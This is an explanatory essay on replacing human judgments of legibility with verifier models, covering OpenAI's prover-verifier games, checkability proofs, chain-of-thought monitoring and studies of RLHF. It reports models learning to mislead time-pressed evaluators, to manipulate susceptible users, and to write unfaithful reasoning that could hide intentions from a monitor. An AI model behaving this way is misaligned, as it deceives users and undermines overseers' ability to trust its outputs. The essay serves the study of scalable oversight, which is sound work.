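# Replacing Human Judgments of Legibility with Verifier Models

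## The human judgments that a verifier model would replace

A language model can justify an answer by writing out the steps that lead to it. These steps help readers only if they are legible, meaning that readers can follow them and would notice a mistake. Developers can improve legibility directly by having people write clear examples for the model to copy or say which of its answers they find clear. Alternatively, developers can train a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker verifier model can check, in the hope that people will find them easier to check too.

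In July 2024 OpenAI reported an experiment of this kind on grade-school maths problems. The strong model had roughly a thousand times the pretraining compute of the weak one, and people working under time limits judged the resulting solutions more accurately. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, says the method "reduces the reliance on human demonstrations or judgments regarding legibility". It adds that this autonomy matters for aligning future superintelligent systems, where the goal is to keep AI in line with human values "without direct human oversight". But it also says that the work covered one dataset and "still requires ground truth labels", meaning a trusted record of the right answer to each training problem.

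The caveat limits the claim, because a method that needs an answer key for every problem is autonomous only in a restricted sense. How restricted depends on which human judgments one counts.

### Feedback, chains of thought and oversight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on human judgment. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. First, people judge a set of the model's responses, often by picking the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgments. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. The reward model therefore already stands in for people during most of the training. A verifier model does much the same job, but it learns from correct and incorrect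 solutions rather than from people's opinions.

The text to be judged is usually a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Writing one tends to raise accuracy, and it can also serve as a justification, but it isn't guaranteed to be readable. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), the technical account of OpenAI's experiment, reports that when training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times, and late in training became largely unintelligible while still ending in the correct number. According to OpenAI, evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimized ones.

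Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Many of these methods rest on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In OpenAI's experiment, the stronger model, called the prover, writes an answer with its justification, and the verifier judges whether the justified answer is correct. The verifier could in principle be a person or an ordinary program, but here it is a small language model. The prover plays two roles in training. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it.

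### Four inputs on one problem

In one of OpenAI's sample problems, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The task is to find the father's age. A person could contribute at least four different things here.

The person could write a demonstration: Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45. The model learns by imitating text like this.

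The person could instead rate clarity. Before the verifier training, OpenAI's model wrote a solution that gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9 and the father's as 9 × 5 = 45. This is correct, but the square is an odd way to write "three times Aliya's age", and a child would probably stumble on it. After five rounds of training, the model named each quantity before calculating it. A rater would presumably prefer the later version, but that preference wouldn't show whether 45 is right, since both versions give that answer.

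For a problem whose answer is 45, the correctness label is just that number. Once someone has solved the problem and recorded the answer, a program can check any number of solutions against it. The label doesn't cover the steps, so a solution with two errors that cancel out would pass.

The last human contribution is deciding whether to trust the output. The person deciding has the solution but no answer key, and bears the consequences of missing an error. In one of OpenAI's samples, the sneaky prover calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The sentences are about as tidy as those in the honest solutions, and the arithmetic is right. The mistake is using the five to calculate Shawna's age when it applies to her father's.

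RLHF tends to combine several of these judgments into one signal. If a user clicks a thumbs-up, the developer cannot tell whether the answer was clear, looked right or was merely pleasant to read. OpenAI's claim also covers more than one of them. Its wording about demonstrations and legibility concerns the first two inputs, OpenAI concedes the third in a caveat, and the phrase about direct human oversight extends to the fourth.

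When the prover is trained, the verifier's score replaces human ratings of how clear each solution is. Both models still began with a small amount of supervised training on mathematical derivations that people had written. Kirchner and colleagues also ran the procedure on models without that maths-specific preparation and saw qualitatively similar training dynamics, so the demonstrations may matter less than one would think, at least for easy problems. The method still requires a correctness label for every problem.

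The decision to trust also stays with people, and the paper is more modest about this than the announcement. Kirchner and colleagues write that legibility training will help humans evaluate the work of more capable models, and that legibility to humans "is what we eventually care about". People were also needed to test whether the method had worked. After training, contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false, and without their answers there would be no evidence that a small model's standards are related to a human reader's.

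### Why replace the raters

The most obvious reason to replace human judgments is their cost. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The first is what developers actually want, such as correctness, which typically takes experts without a time limit to establish. The second is the rating that individual people give under time pressure. The third is a cheap automatic imitation of that rating. Training usually optimizes the third because the other two are too expensive.

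In their own study, they allowed three minutes for each judgment on a reading question and paid $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if not. Their training set for the task had 8,525 questions, so having humans judge one answer to each would take about 426 hours and cost roughly $13,000 to $26,000. Reinforcement learning usually samples far more than one answer per question. This would all be to train a model with seven billion parameters, which was small even then.

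Model judges are faster than human ones, but someone has to check them first. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) had experts examine mathematical solutions for false positives, meaning right answers reached by unsound reasoning. It then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the work, after the model's decisions achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 against the experts'. Kirchner and colleagues also cite scale as a reason for using small verifiers, and add that researchers can easily vary the gap in ability between two models in an experiment, which is hard to do with people.

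Human raters can also misjudge what they read. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate model outputs, found that fluent language and the presence of citations strongly influenced their judgments and could mask factual errors. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI developer Anthropic, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

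### When approval becomes the target

If raters have such weaknesses, a model trained to please them may learn to exploit the weaknesses instead of getting better at the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with real people. They called the effect "U-Sophistry", where U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from the deception that researchers had deliberately induced in earlier experiments.

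They used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. For the reading task, they trained two reward models, one on human evaluations of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' outputs. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for the second task. A pilot had shown that their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

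Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions per task and did not know which was which. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

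| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since on the programs evaluators spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model was better at inventing or selecting evidence and at sticking to one line of argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators read the code less and relied more on simple tests that it could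 pass.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less. On the programs, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. But on the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure, because the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on its argument for it.

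These results appeared at ICLR 2025, and other researchers have since seriously challenged them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading passages had been cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage. A model in that position cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to sound correct. When the three researchers reran the general-preference setting with full passages, a newer model and chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the harmful pattern disappeared.

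The rerun by Chandna and colleagues also has limits, since it repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their own check does not fully support this. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model and the prompting, accuracy fell to near chance but no longer declined as the reward increased. In the programming task, truncation affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has shown how that changed the result. According to the critique, the original team regards limited information as part of a realistic simulation of hurried human supervision. That may be so, but the published paper did not mention it. The table is best read as a measurement of how these particular models affected these evaluators, not as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

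Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and other studies support this. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behave well with everyone else. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a systematic shift towards indifference to truth in two small Llama models after RLHF. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), fine-tuning on preferences made models more committed to their answers, including deceptive ones, but barely changed their reported beliefs. Readers preferred deceptive answers more often when those answers were committed.

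The evidence is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 29.7 percent of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, against 16.0 percent on average. But these set-ups also produced about four times as many claims, and once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, inaccuracy was not associated with greater persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that supervised training on persuasive text made a model moderately better at changing attitudes, and that further preference optimization had no measurable additional effect. The incentive seems real, but its strength in a well-built training pipeline is still unknown.

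Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove the incentive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an evaluator with occasional errors is serviceable as an adviser, but if it has final authority over an optimizer running for thousands of iterations, the optimizer will find the errors and build on them. OpenAI's sneaky prover is meant to find such errors early, so that the verifier can train on them in the next round. This requires something other than the verifier to establish that the sneaky solutions are wrong, and OpenAI's experiment used the answer key.

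## Legibility, checkability and the properties confused with them

A verifier model can replace human judgments of legibility only if both measure the same property, but researchers use "legibility" to mean several different properties. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, list the definitions in earlier work and find them inconsistent. Some researchers test whether a weak model can reject bad answers. Others ask people how understandable a text is, or have a strong model look for meaningless passages. A text can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

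### Spotting errors

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a person, or another trusted system, can understand it well enough to spot any error. They compare legible solutions to written court opinions, which support public trust by giving the reasons for a decision.

Legibility is awkward to measure because it depends partly on whether a reader can spot errors, and a correct solution has none. Testing whether the reader would have noticed an error requires incorrect solutions that resemble the correct one. This is why checkability, the formal version of legibility, involves an adversary.

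Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution, including its final answer. The correctness indicator c(x, z) is 1 if the final answer matches the ground-truth label and 0 otherwise. The verifier's score v(x, z), or convincingness, lies between 0 and 1. The helpful prover h writes the solution h(x), and H is the family of models to which this prover belongs. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold (∀ means "for every" and ⟹ means "implies"):

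- Completeness: ∀x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1
- Soundness: ∀s ∈ H, ∀x, c(x, s(x)) = 0 ⟹ v(x, s(x)) = 0

Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier gives each of its solutions full marks. Soundness means that no prover from the same family can write an incorrect solution that scores above zero. Neither condition is enough alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything satisfies completeness as long as the helpful prover is always right.

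Both conditions apply to a prover and a verifier across a whole set of problems, so checkability is not a property of a single solution. The conditions also depend on the verifier's limits. If the verifier could solve every problem itself, it could compare final answers, and a prover that gave only the correct answer, with no reasoning, would count as checkable. Kirchner and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the verifier cannot produce a solution without the prover's help, no matter how much data it has.

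With a verifier of that kind, the conditions do constrain what the prover writes. Take the earlier problem about Shawna's father, whose age is 45. If the verifier can't compute the age itself, it can't distinguish a bare "45" from a bare "75", so it must accept both or neither. Soundness rules out accepting both. Completeness then requires the prover to write something that lets the verifier distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

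No neural network meets either condition on every problem, so experiments use relaxed versions. For completeness, the helpful prover should solve most problems (a high pass rate), and the verifier should accept most of the correct solutions (high recall). For soundness, the verifier should accept few incorrect solutions (a low false positive rate) from an adversary, the sneaky prover, that has had a limited amount of training. Suppose the helpful prover solves 80 of 100 problems and the verifier accepts 76 of those 80 solutions. The pass rate is 80 percent and the recall is 95 percent. If the sneaky prover writes 100 incorrect solutions and the verifier accepts 10, the false positive rate is 10 percent.

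The false positive rate is the hardest of these figures to interpret, because a more persistent adversary might have raised it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore compare verifiers by how they rank across several attacks, and do not claim that any verifier is sound. They wanted attacks that stay fairly close to the helpful prover's solutions, so that the verifier learns to notice small errors that invalidate a conclusion. By analogy, they call outputs legible to humans if people accept them as correct and are not fooled by similar-looking incorrect outputs.

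Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that strict completeness mixes up checkability and correctness. The prover in the example above fails it because of the 20 problems it got wrong, and would fail it even if the verifier had accepted all 80 correct solutions. In their version, the verifier only has to accept the helpful prover's solution when that solution is correct:

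- Conditional completeness: ∀x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 ⟹ v(x, h(x)) = 1

This condition is closer to ordinary usage, since a student can get some problems wrong and still write clear proofs for the others. But a prover that is always wrong satisfies it automatically, because it never gives the verifier a correct solution to accept. In Kim and Lee's system, a separate model supplies the answers, so correctness depends on that model.

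### Which adversaries count

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the helpful prover's own family, meaning models of a certain size and architecture, trained with certain algorithms. They wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a given kind, so the verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that people will ask for answers. The restriction also makes testing more manageable, because researchers can train a sneaky prover from the same starting model but cannot try every text that might fool the verifier. They cannot train every prover in the family either, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to establish robustness to all of them.

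The drawback is that developers have to establish soundness again for each new kind of prover. A verifier that withstands one family may still accept incorrect solutions from a larger model, or from a person who has studied its weaknesses. Kim and Lee drop the restriction and require the verifier to reject every incorrect solution, whoever or whatever wrote it:

- Unrestricted soundness: ∀x, ∀z, c(x, z) = 0 ⟹ v(x, z) = 0

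The two versions of soundness are the same if H contains every possible way of assigning solutions to problems. Kirchner and colleagues assume that H does when they prove that the equilibria of their training game are complete and sound. Any real model family is far smaller, so their experiments test a weaker property than the one in the theorem.

### Following the reasoning

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define legibility without reference to errors. They are interested in monitoring, which means reading a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If a model plans to trick the user into granting it full access to a computer, a monitor can raise the alarm if the plan appears in the text and the monitor can read it. For this purpose, it matters little whether the plan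 is good.

Under one definition, a chain of thought is legible if a person with the user's language skills can follow it without outside help. Legibility scores run from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. A separate score, also from 0 to 4, measures coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's final answer without adding any non-trivial steps.

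Their instructions to the rating model include several answers to one question about the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A chain of thought that cites the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic scores 4 for both legibility and coverage. One that gives only the calculation √25 = 5 scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it does not explain where the 25 comes from. Another, in which the numbers appear as clouds above a lake and a bird sings about the number 5, scores 2 for both.

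In the most revealing example, the chain of thought correctly derives 5, then uses an invented law of triangles to change the answer to 2.92. If the model still gives 5 as its final answer, the chain of thought scores 4 for both legibility and coverage, since a reader can follow it and it contains the necessary steps. If the final answer is 6, the rater gives no score. Emmons and colleagues rate only correct answers because hard problems sometimes confuse a model, and they did not want the scores to reflect its ability. Neither score can therefore be used to detect wrong answers, and Emmons and colleagues do not propose using them that way.

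DeepMind's definition of legibility therefore covers roughly half of what OpenAI's does. Readers will struggle to find errors in a solution they cannot follow, and missing steps leave them less to check. But a text can score 4 on both scales and still contain a mistake that most readers would miss.

### Faithfulness, explainability and persuasiveness

DeepMind's rubric has an exception for multiple-choice questions. A chain of thought gets full marks for coverage if the model writes that it picked an answer at random, because such a statement, if true, leaves nothing out. Emmons and colleagues concede that a model could solve the problem internally and falsely claim to have guessed. A reader could easily follow that chain of thought, but it would be unfaithful.

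An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also say that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers, since an explanation of a mistaken prediction can be faithful. Checkability, by contrast, is defined entirely in terms of correct answers and does not show how the model reached them.

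Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones appear with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The example also shows why soundness must be tested against an adversary. A verifier that accepted highlighted words and rejected highlighted punctuation would be perfectly accurate on this system, but a sneaky version of the system could fool it by highlighting content words when its answer is wrong.

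Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction between legibility and explainability. An explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is right, and can be arbitrarily complex. A legible solution lets the reader verify the answer regardless of how the model found it. For example, if a mathematician guesses a theorem from a drawing and then publishes an algebraic proof, others can check the proof even though it doesn't record how the idea arose. Kirchner and colleagues consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high. That is reasonable if the worry is a wrong answer, but less so if the worry is a model with hidden aims, because a correct proof reveals nothing about those aims.

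Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether evidence of faithfulness and evidence of monitorability come together. They count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's activations represent its content and that representation helps cause the output. They had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code, and found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference is at the edge of statistical significance, but it suggests that the stated step had some influence on the answer.

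They then gave three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and had them vote on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. This jury agreed with the human label 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent that always answering "correct" would have achieved. In a separate study of factual questions with misleading hints, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed the model's answer. This was not evidence that the written reasoning was faithful, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well and seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

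The word "faithful" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful when its rewritten solution ends in the same answer as the original. Other researchers call reasoning faithful when it agrees with the facts in a given passage. A text can be faithful in either of these senses and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Persuasiveness is the property that a careless evaluation is most likely to reward. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing in favour of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful, and argues that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. The verifier's convincingness score measures how persuasive a solution is to the verifier. If the verifier is complete and sound, it gives high scores to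 the helpful prover's solutions and low scores to incorrect ones from the same family. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the prover has learned to produce whatever the verifier scores highly.

### Five hard cases

The table applies these definitions to five texts, each read by a person without special tools. DeepMind wrote its rubric for chains of thought, so extending it to code and formal proofs takes some interpretation.

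| Case | Can the reader follow it? | Is all the reasoning there? | Would the reader spot an error? | What would a complete and sound verifier do? | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid solution with one wrong step and a wrong answer | Yes | Not rated | Only by questioning that step | Reject it | Unknown |
| Bare correct answer | Yes | No | Only by solving the problem | Reject it, unless it can test the answer itself | Gives no account |
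| Correct argument in a language the reader lacks | No | Yes | No | Accept it, if the prover normally writes this way | Unknown |
| Efficient but opaque sorting code | Barely | No | Unlikely | Depends on what it can test | Gives no account |
| Computer-checked proof that nobody can read | No | Yes | No | Accept it | Unknown |

A solution can be lucid but wrong, like the sneaky prover's earlier attempt at the problem about Shawna's father, which reached 75 by applying the five to the wrong person. Anyone can follow it, but its legibility in OpenAI's sense depends on the reader, because some people would catch the mistake and others would check only the multiplication.

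If the wrong step leaves the final answer intact, the correctness indicator is still 1, and if the helpful prover wrote the solution, completeness requires the verifier to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues told their human contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A careful contractor would therefore mark this solution false, while an ideal verifier would give it the highest score.

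Roytburg and colleagues criticize measures of efficiency using the example of a chain of thought that consists only of "the answer is 5". It is as short as it can be and never repeats itself or changes direction, but most people would not call it reasoning. For some problems, though, a reader needs only the answer to check it. If the task is to find two factors of 10,403 and the answer is 101 and 103, a reader who could not have found them can still multiply them. But if the answer is that someone is 45 years old, the reader has to redo the problem to check it.

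DeepMind's example of an argument in an unfamiliar language is a complete German solution to the triangle problem, which was posed in English. The solution scores 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because it is not in the language of the question. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because a monitor should notice an unexpected change of language, but they admit that it may not suit tasks such as translation. A verifier that reads German would have no reason to mark the solution down. Completeness and soundness don't push the prover to use a language, notation or vocabulary that the reader knows. The reader can easily have German translated, but there may be no easy remedy for a style of argument that only models find natural.

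The 2024 paper uses a bitonic sorter as an example of illegible code. This algorithm sorts a list by comparing and swapping elements in a fixed pattern, so a computer can make many of the comparisons at once. Compact versions select the pairs through bitwise operations on positions in the list. A programmer can read each line without seeing why the program sorts correctly, and reversing one comparison would produce a broken program that looks much the same. The code also contains no argument that it works. Running it on thousands of lists can provide good evidence that it does, but doesn't make the code easier to understand.

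Unlike a lucid mistake, a formal proof can be correct but unreadable. Its author writes every inference in a language that a small program can check against fixed rules. If the program has no bugs, no adversary from any model family can get it to accept an invalid proof, which is a stronger guarantee than the soundness that Kirchner and colleagues require. But the proof may run to millions of lines that no person could follow. People still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses what they meant, and reading the proof would not settle that.

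### What clarity ratings and verifier scores measure

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) uses a typical clarity questionnaire. In the study, 100 people read reasoning about short passages of facts, with 25 people for each of four kinds of text. They rated statements from 1 to 5, including one that they could follow each step without confusion. On that statement, raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46, summaries of that reasoning 4.54, and reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts 4.84.

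That statement measures legibility in DeepMind's sense. Another, that the reasoning had no major gaps, measures coverage as the reader perceives it. A third, that the reasoning was consistent with the facts provided, measures something closer to correctness. Bhambri and colleagues grouped the last two under "faithfulness", although neither concerns how the model reached its answer. The questionnaire also included no mistake for participants to find, so high ratings do not show that they would have found one. People rated the raw DeepSeek-R1 text lowest, but it was the most useful text for training three of the researchers' four models, as measured by their accuracy.

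Clarity ratings can also reflect how persuasive a text is. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgments of model outputs with experts' judgments and found that crowdworkers trusted assertive outputs more and were less likely to identify factual errors and inconsistencies in them. A reader who finds a text confident and fluent may report that it has no gaps only because nothing prompted them to look.

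The human test in the 2024 paper avoids some of these problems because it measured how often people reached the right verdict rather than asking them to rate clarity. The instructions mentioned clarity, but contractors could only answer true or false, and Kirchner and colleagues told them to be lenient about language. The result is the human counterpart of the verifier's recall and false positive rate, and it comes much closer to measuring error detection than a questionnaire does. But it can miss differences that readers would care about, since someone may judge an ugly solution correctly and still dislike reading it.

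The verifier's score estimates whether the final answer is right. It does not measure whether a person could follow the text, whether every step is valid or whether the text is faithful. It may not measure correctness well either. Kirchner and colleagues warn that if helpful and sneaky provers write in noticeably different styles, the verifier may learn to recognize the style rather than correctness.

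Model judges can also approve a text that experts reject. In one case that Li and colleagues examined, a program reserved enough memory for two copies of a string plus the character that marks its end. DeepSeek-14B wrote that extra end markers inside the string would make the program underestimate its length, so the copies would overflow the reserved memory. The argument sounds technical and is easy enough to follow, but it is wrong. The copying functions stop at the same marker as the measuring function, so they never copy more than the program measured. All three model jurors accepted the analysis, and both human reviewers rejected it.

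This was typical of the jury, which called only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses incorrect across the three models the researchers tested. A human expert with the same information agreed moderately with the original human labels, while the jury agreed only slightly with either person. The jurors were general-purpose models following a prompt, with no training against a sneaky prover, so a verifier with that training might do better.

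A verifier's score and a human clarity rating can thus differ in either direction. The verifier may accept an argument in German or a formal proof that the reader cannot follow, and it should reject a clear solution that contains a fatal mistake. OpenAI's method can work without the two agreeing on every text, but training against the verifier must produce solutions that people can also judge as correct or incorrect. The definitions of completeness and soundness do not guarantee this.

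## Training a strong model against a weak verifier

Kirchner and colleagues train models towards completeness and soundness by treating the prover and the verifier as players in a game. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since 1985.

### From interactive proofs to learned ones

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The prover may be lying, so the verifier relies only on what it can check itself.

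Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C contains any error, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such tests. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions this test, Freivalds' check, as one with a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the prover does.

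A verifier that can also ask questions is much more powerful. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, recount the classical result that a verifier limited to polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem) can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning such a prover. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the prover sends a single message and the verifier cannot reply, the verifier can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found, as with a large Sudoku. Kirchner and colleagues place their method closest to NP because the prover gives one written solution, which the verifier can only score.

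In the classical theory, a person designs the verifier's checks. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a game for training neural networks to learn them. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for being right. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes. The players therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

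Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn which question they face. They wanted a version in which every equilibrium (a state where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) is a complete and sound way of checking claims.

The game works when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it sees the question. The prover then has to respond to a fixed standard, and the verifier does best with a standard that only honest arguments can meet. Most other versions fail. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can choose to give the right answer and ignore the prover. If the prover has to commit first, the verifier can use any informative message to say no when it should, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If both choose at once, a good protocol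 is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier always ignores the prover.

One test of the idea used small images of red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign. The verifier had to classify the plus as blue or not, but could see only part of the image. The prover saw the whole image and was trained to make the verifier answer "blue" every time. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

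A verifier could reach high accuracy in training without checking anything, by learning some quirk in the prover's messages that happens to go with the wrong answer. Anil and colleagues tested for this by freezing the verifier and giving the prover more resources. When they trained the prover further, the verifier still rejected every image without a blue plus, and when they optimized the messages directly, it rejected 99 percent. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. The tables label these figures "precision", but they fit the perfect recall reported beside them only if they are rates of correct rejection. The figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

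Hammond and Adam-Day show that the match between equilibria and valid protocols depends on restrictions that Anil and colleagues place on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, some problems can have equilibria that are not valid protocols and valid protocols that are not equilibria.

### The game and its equilibrium

Kirchner and colleagues keep the verifier as the leader but have it judge whether a written solution is correct instead of answering the question itself. The prover writes solutions in both the helpful role, h, and the sneaky role, s. As before, c(x, z) is the correctness indicator and v(x, z) is the verifier's score.

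The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a loss that is zero when the score matches the correctness indicator and positive otherwise. The verifier therefore minimizes the loss by scoring correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0, whichever role produced them.

The prover's utility is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

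The second number inside r records whether the solution suits the role. It is 1 for a correct helpful solution or an incorrect sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. The reward r has to meet two conditions:

- Any solution that suits the role earns more than any solution that does not: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂.
- Among solutions that suit the role, a higher score earns more: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

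Game theorists call the outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a strategy after considering how the follower will best respond, and the follower then plays that response. Similarly, a sensible examiner considers how students might exploit a marking scheme before publishing it, because students will write whatever the scheme rewards, even if they haven't done the work.

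Theorem 1 connects this game to checkability. It assumes that the prover's model family contains every possible assignment of solutions to problems, and that each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Under these assumptions, a verifier v and a helpful prover h are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover s.

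One direction of the proof starts from a complete and sound pair. Let the sneaky prover write any incorrect solution to each problem. The helpful prover's solutions are correct and score 1, so it earns the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover can't gain by switching, because every incorrect solution scores 0 and a correct one would break the first condition on r and earn less. The verifier makes no mistakes, so its loss is zero. None of the three can do better, so this is an equilibrium.

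The other direction shows by contradiction that the pair is complete and sound at an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If it got the problem right but scored less than 1, the verifier's loss would not be zero. Zero loss also means that any incorrect solution the sneaky prover currently writes scores 0, so if another incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it.

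### A verifier that already knows the answers

The second half of the proof depends on the verifier having a strategy with zero loss. Kirchner and colleagues assume this without giving a reason. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem for their own version of the game, explain that a perfect classifier would achieve zero loss. Such a verifier's score always equals the correctness indicator, so in effect it has the answer key.

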